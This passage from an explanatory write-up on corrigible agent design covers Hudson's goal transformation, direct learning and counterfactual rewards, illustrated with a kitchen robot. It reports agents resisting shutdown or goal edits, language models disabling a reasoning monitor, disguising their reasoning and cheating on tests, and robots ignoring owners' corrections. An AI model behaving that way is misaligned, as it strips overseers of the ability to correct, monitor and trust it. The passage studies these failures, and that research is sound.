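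Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the chance of an authorised update never changes which actions are best. Until the first update request, the agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent still pursuing it would. The proof assumes that people and other machines don't treat the agent differently because of its goal, though Hudson expects people to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent in practice. Because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, it can't raise the reward by tampering with its goal.

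Hudson tested the design in three experiments. The shutdown grid had two shutdown tiles, one the agent was meant to obey and one it was meant to disable. Over 64 training runs, transformed agents accepted the authorised shutdown 89 and 92 per cent of the time in the two layouts where it could occur. The tile sent a signal only 90 per cent of the time, so they accepted nearly every shutdown it signalled. No other kind of agent reached 10 per cent. In the fruit grid, transformed agents accepted between 95 and 98 per cent of updates, whether fruit was plentiful or scarce. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates took 96 per cent of them when fruit was plentiful and 74 per cent when it was scarce.

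In the third experiment, three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) had to write code to pass tests that honest code could not pass, while a monitor read their reasoning and would stop any code that came from cheating. Given the option, they disabled the monitor 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none. They cheated on the tests as often as before, which was intended, because the design preserves the original goal. However, the prompt told them to think and write as though they would disable the monitor, without actually disabling it. The result may therefore reflect how well the models follow an explicit instruction more than how a model trained on the transformed goal would behave.

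The agent's predictions are a weak point. It has to estimate the value of refusing an edit, but a well-trained agent almost never refuses, so it gradually stops collecting evidence about refusal. A kitchen robot can easily predict that it would go on making tea, but after years of accepting edits it would be guessing what would happen if it refused one. Hudson suggests making the agent sometimes refuse at random during training. Hudson also notes that an agent can prevent an update as a side effect of something else, or do serious damage before anyone sends one. An extension of the design penalises the agent for building other agents that resist correction, but the designer needs a list of the actions that would create them.

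The transformed robot also does not prepare for the edit. It shops as though it will refuse, so it buys only tea. This follows from Hudson's definition of corrigibility, which requires that the prospect of an authorised update not affect what the agent does beforehand. The designer could write some preparation into the original goal, as Holtman did with the penalty for being unable to serve the new goal.

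In an active inference agent, the planner would have to choose each action without adding up scores over later steps, and use the full sum only to predict the value of refusing. Hudson applied the transformation to reward-trained networks and prompted language models, and no published work seems to have applied it to an active inference agent.

### Making C depend on what the owner wants

In the three designs above, the robot accepts an edit that makes things worse by its present C. This loss disappears if C is about satisfying the owner's wishes, because typing "coffee" then tells the robot what she wants without changing its goal. For example, C could give 0.9 to serving whichever drink she wants and 0.1 to serving the other.

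Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she wants tea, and expects her to type what she really wants. If it blocks her, it makes tea and is wrong one time in five, so the drink scores 0.2 × 2.303 + 0.8 × 0.105 = 0.545, where lower is better, and the 0.5 for blocking brings the total to 1.045. If it lets her in, it always makes the right drink and scores 0.105. Learning what she wants is worth another 0.500 nats in G, which lowers this score to −0.395. The robot now prefers letting her in by 1.44 nats. At a precision of 1 it still blocks her 19 per cent of the time, but at a precision of 8 it almost never does. The advantage of letting her in grows with the number of drinks, whereas in the original robot a longer horizon made blocking more attractive.

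In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it cannot see, and treats the user's actions as evidence about it. Their Claim 4 is that such an agent's only possible instrumental goal for this evidence is to make it more informative about the intended function. The claim requires that the evidence affects the world only through the agent's actions, that the user's wishes do not influence how the world changes, and that the reward does not depend on the evidence. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learning agent that trusts the user visits the user as soon as possible. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies a similar idea to shutdown, and identifies the conditions under which a robot that knows its estimate of utility may be wrong will let a person turn it off.

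The agent may try to learn what the user wants in ways the user dislikes, such as the forceful interrogation that Everitt and colleagues mention. Epistemic value could make this worse in active inference, because the kitchen robot gets credit for learning what its owner wants even when the answer could not change what it makes, for example when there is only tea in the house.

The design fails when the robot misreads the evidence. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that she wants tea, and thinks that an owner who wants coffee would type "coffee" 95 per cent of the time. If it also thinks that an owner who wants tea would type "coffee" by mistake more than about 10.6 per cent of the time, it will still consider tea more likely after she types "coffee", and will carry on making tea. If it began 99 per cent sure, that threshold falls to about 1 per cent. The robot opens the door for her and lets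 her type, but ignores the result, so she might think it has accepted the change until she tastes the drink.

Repeating herself might help. If the robot puts the chance of a mistake at 0.2 and regards each mistake as independent, her second attempt convinces it. If it suspects that a stranger is at the keyboard, or that the keyboard is faulty, she may fail however many times she tries. The robot cannot learn from experience how reliable she is, because it never observes what she really wants. According to Everitt and colleagues, the designer therefore has to specify how wishes lead to evidence. One suggestion is to assume that people choose by a softmax over how well each option serves their wishes, but this does not describe evidence the agent has tampered with. *Human Control* cites earlier work showing that an agent of this type may ignore instructions if its prior is inaccurate or if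 the person is less rational than it assumes.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a design that avoids modelling the user's wishes. The agent uses a counterfactual reward function, which is the one the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Claim 5 is that, under the three assumptions made for the TI-considering agent, the only instrumental goal this agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that it would then have received the reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

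For the kitchen robot, the harmless policy could be to leave the door open and stand still. If the robot predicts that its owner would type "coffee" under that policy, it makes coffee whether or not she gets in. Blocking the edit then scores worse (0.605) than allowing it (0.105), so the robot gains nothing by keeping her out.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same method to a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot maximises its combined reward, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. They prevent this by basing the drinks reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every identity card. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults, without having to check their cards.

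The counterfactual agent can ignore a real correction that would not have happened under the harmless policy. Suppose the kitchen robot makes its owner tea, she dislikes it, and types "coffee". If the robot had stood still, she would have had no tea to dislike and might not have typed anything, so the robot goes on making tea. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the method is unsuitable when people need actual control over the agent. Their alternative bases the reward on events that the agent cannot influence. At the concert, people check 1 per cent of customers at random, and the robot's drinks reward depends only on what those checks find.

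In case the learning goes wrong, Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn what the user wants but be TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. It would then have no reason to stop the user from replacing that process with one that adopts whatever reward function the user installs. If typing "coffee" failed to persuade the kitchen robot, its owner could switch off the interpretation and set the numbers directly.

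In the active inference literature, the closest thing to this design is an agent that acts on its model of another person's preferences. Da Costa and colleagues outline such an agent, a robot that avoids harming people, but their outline is conceptual. Nobody appears to have tested direct learning or a counterfactual C in an active inference agent that faces an edit.
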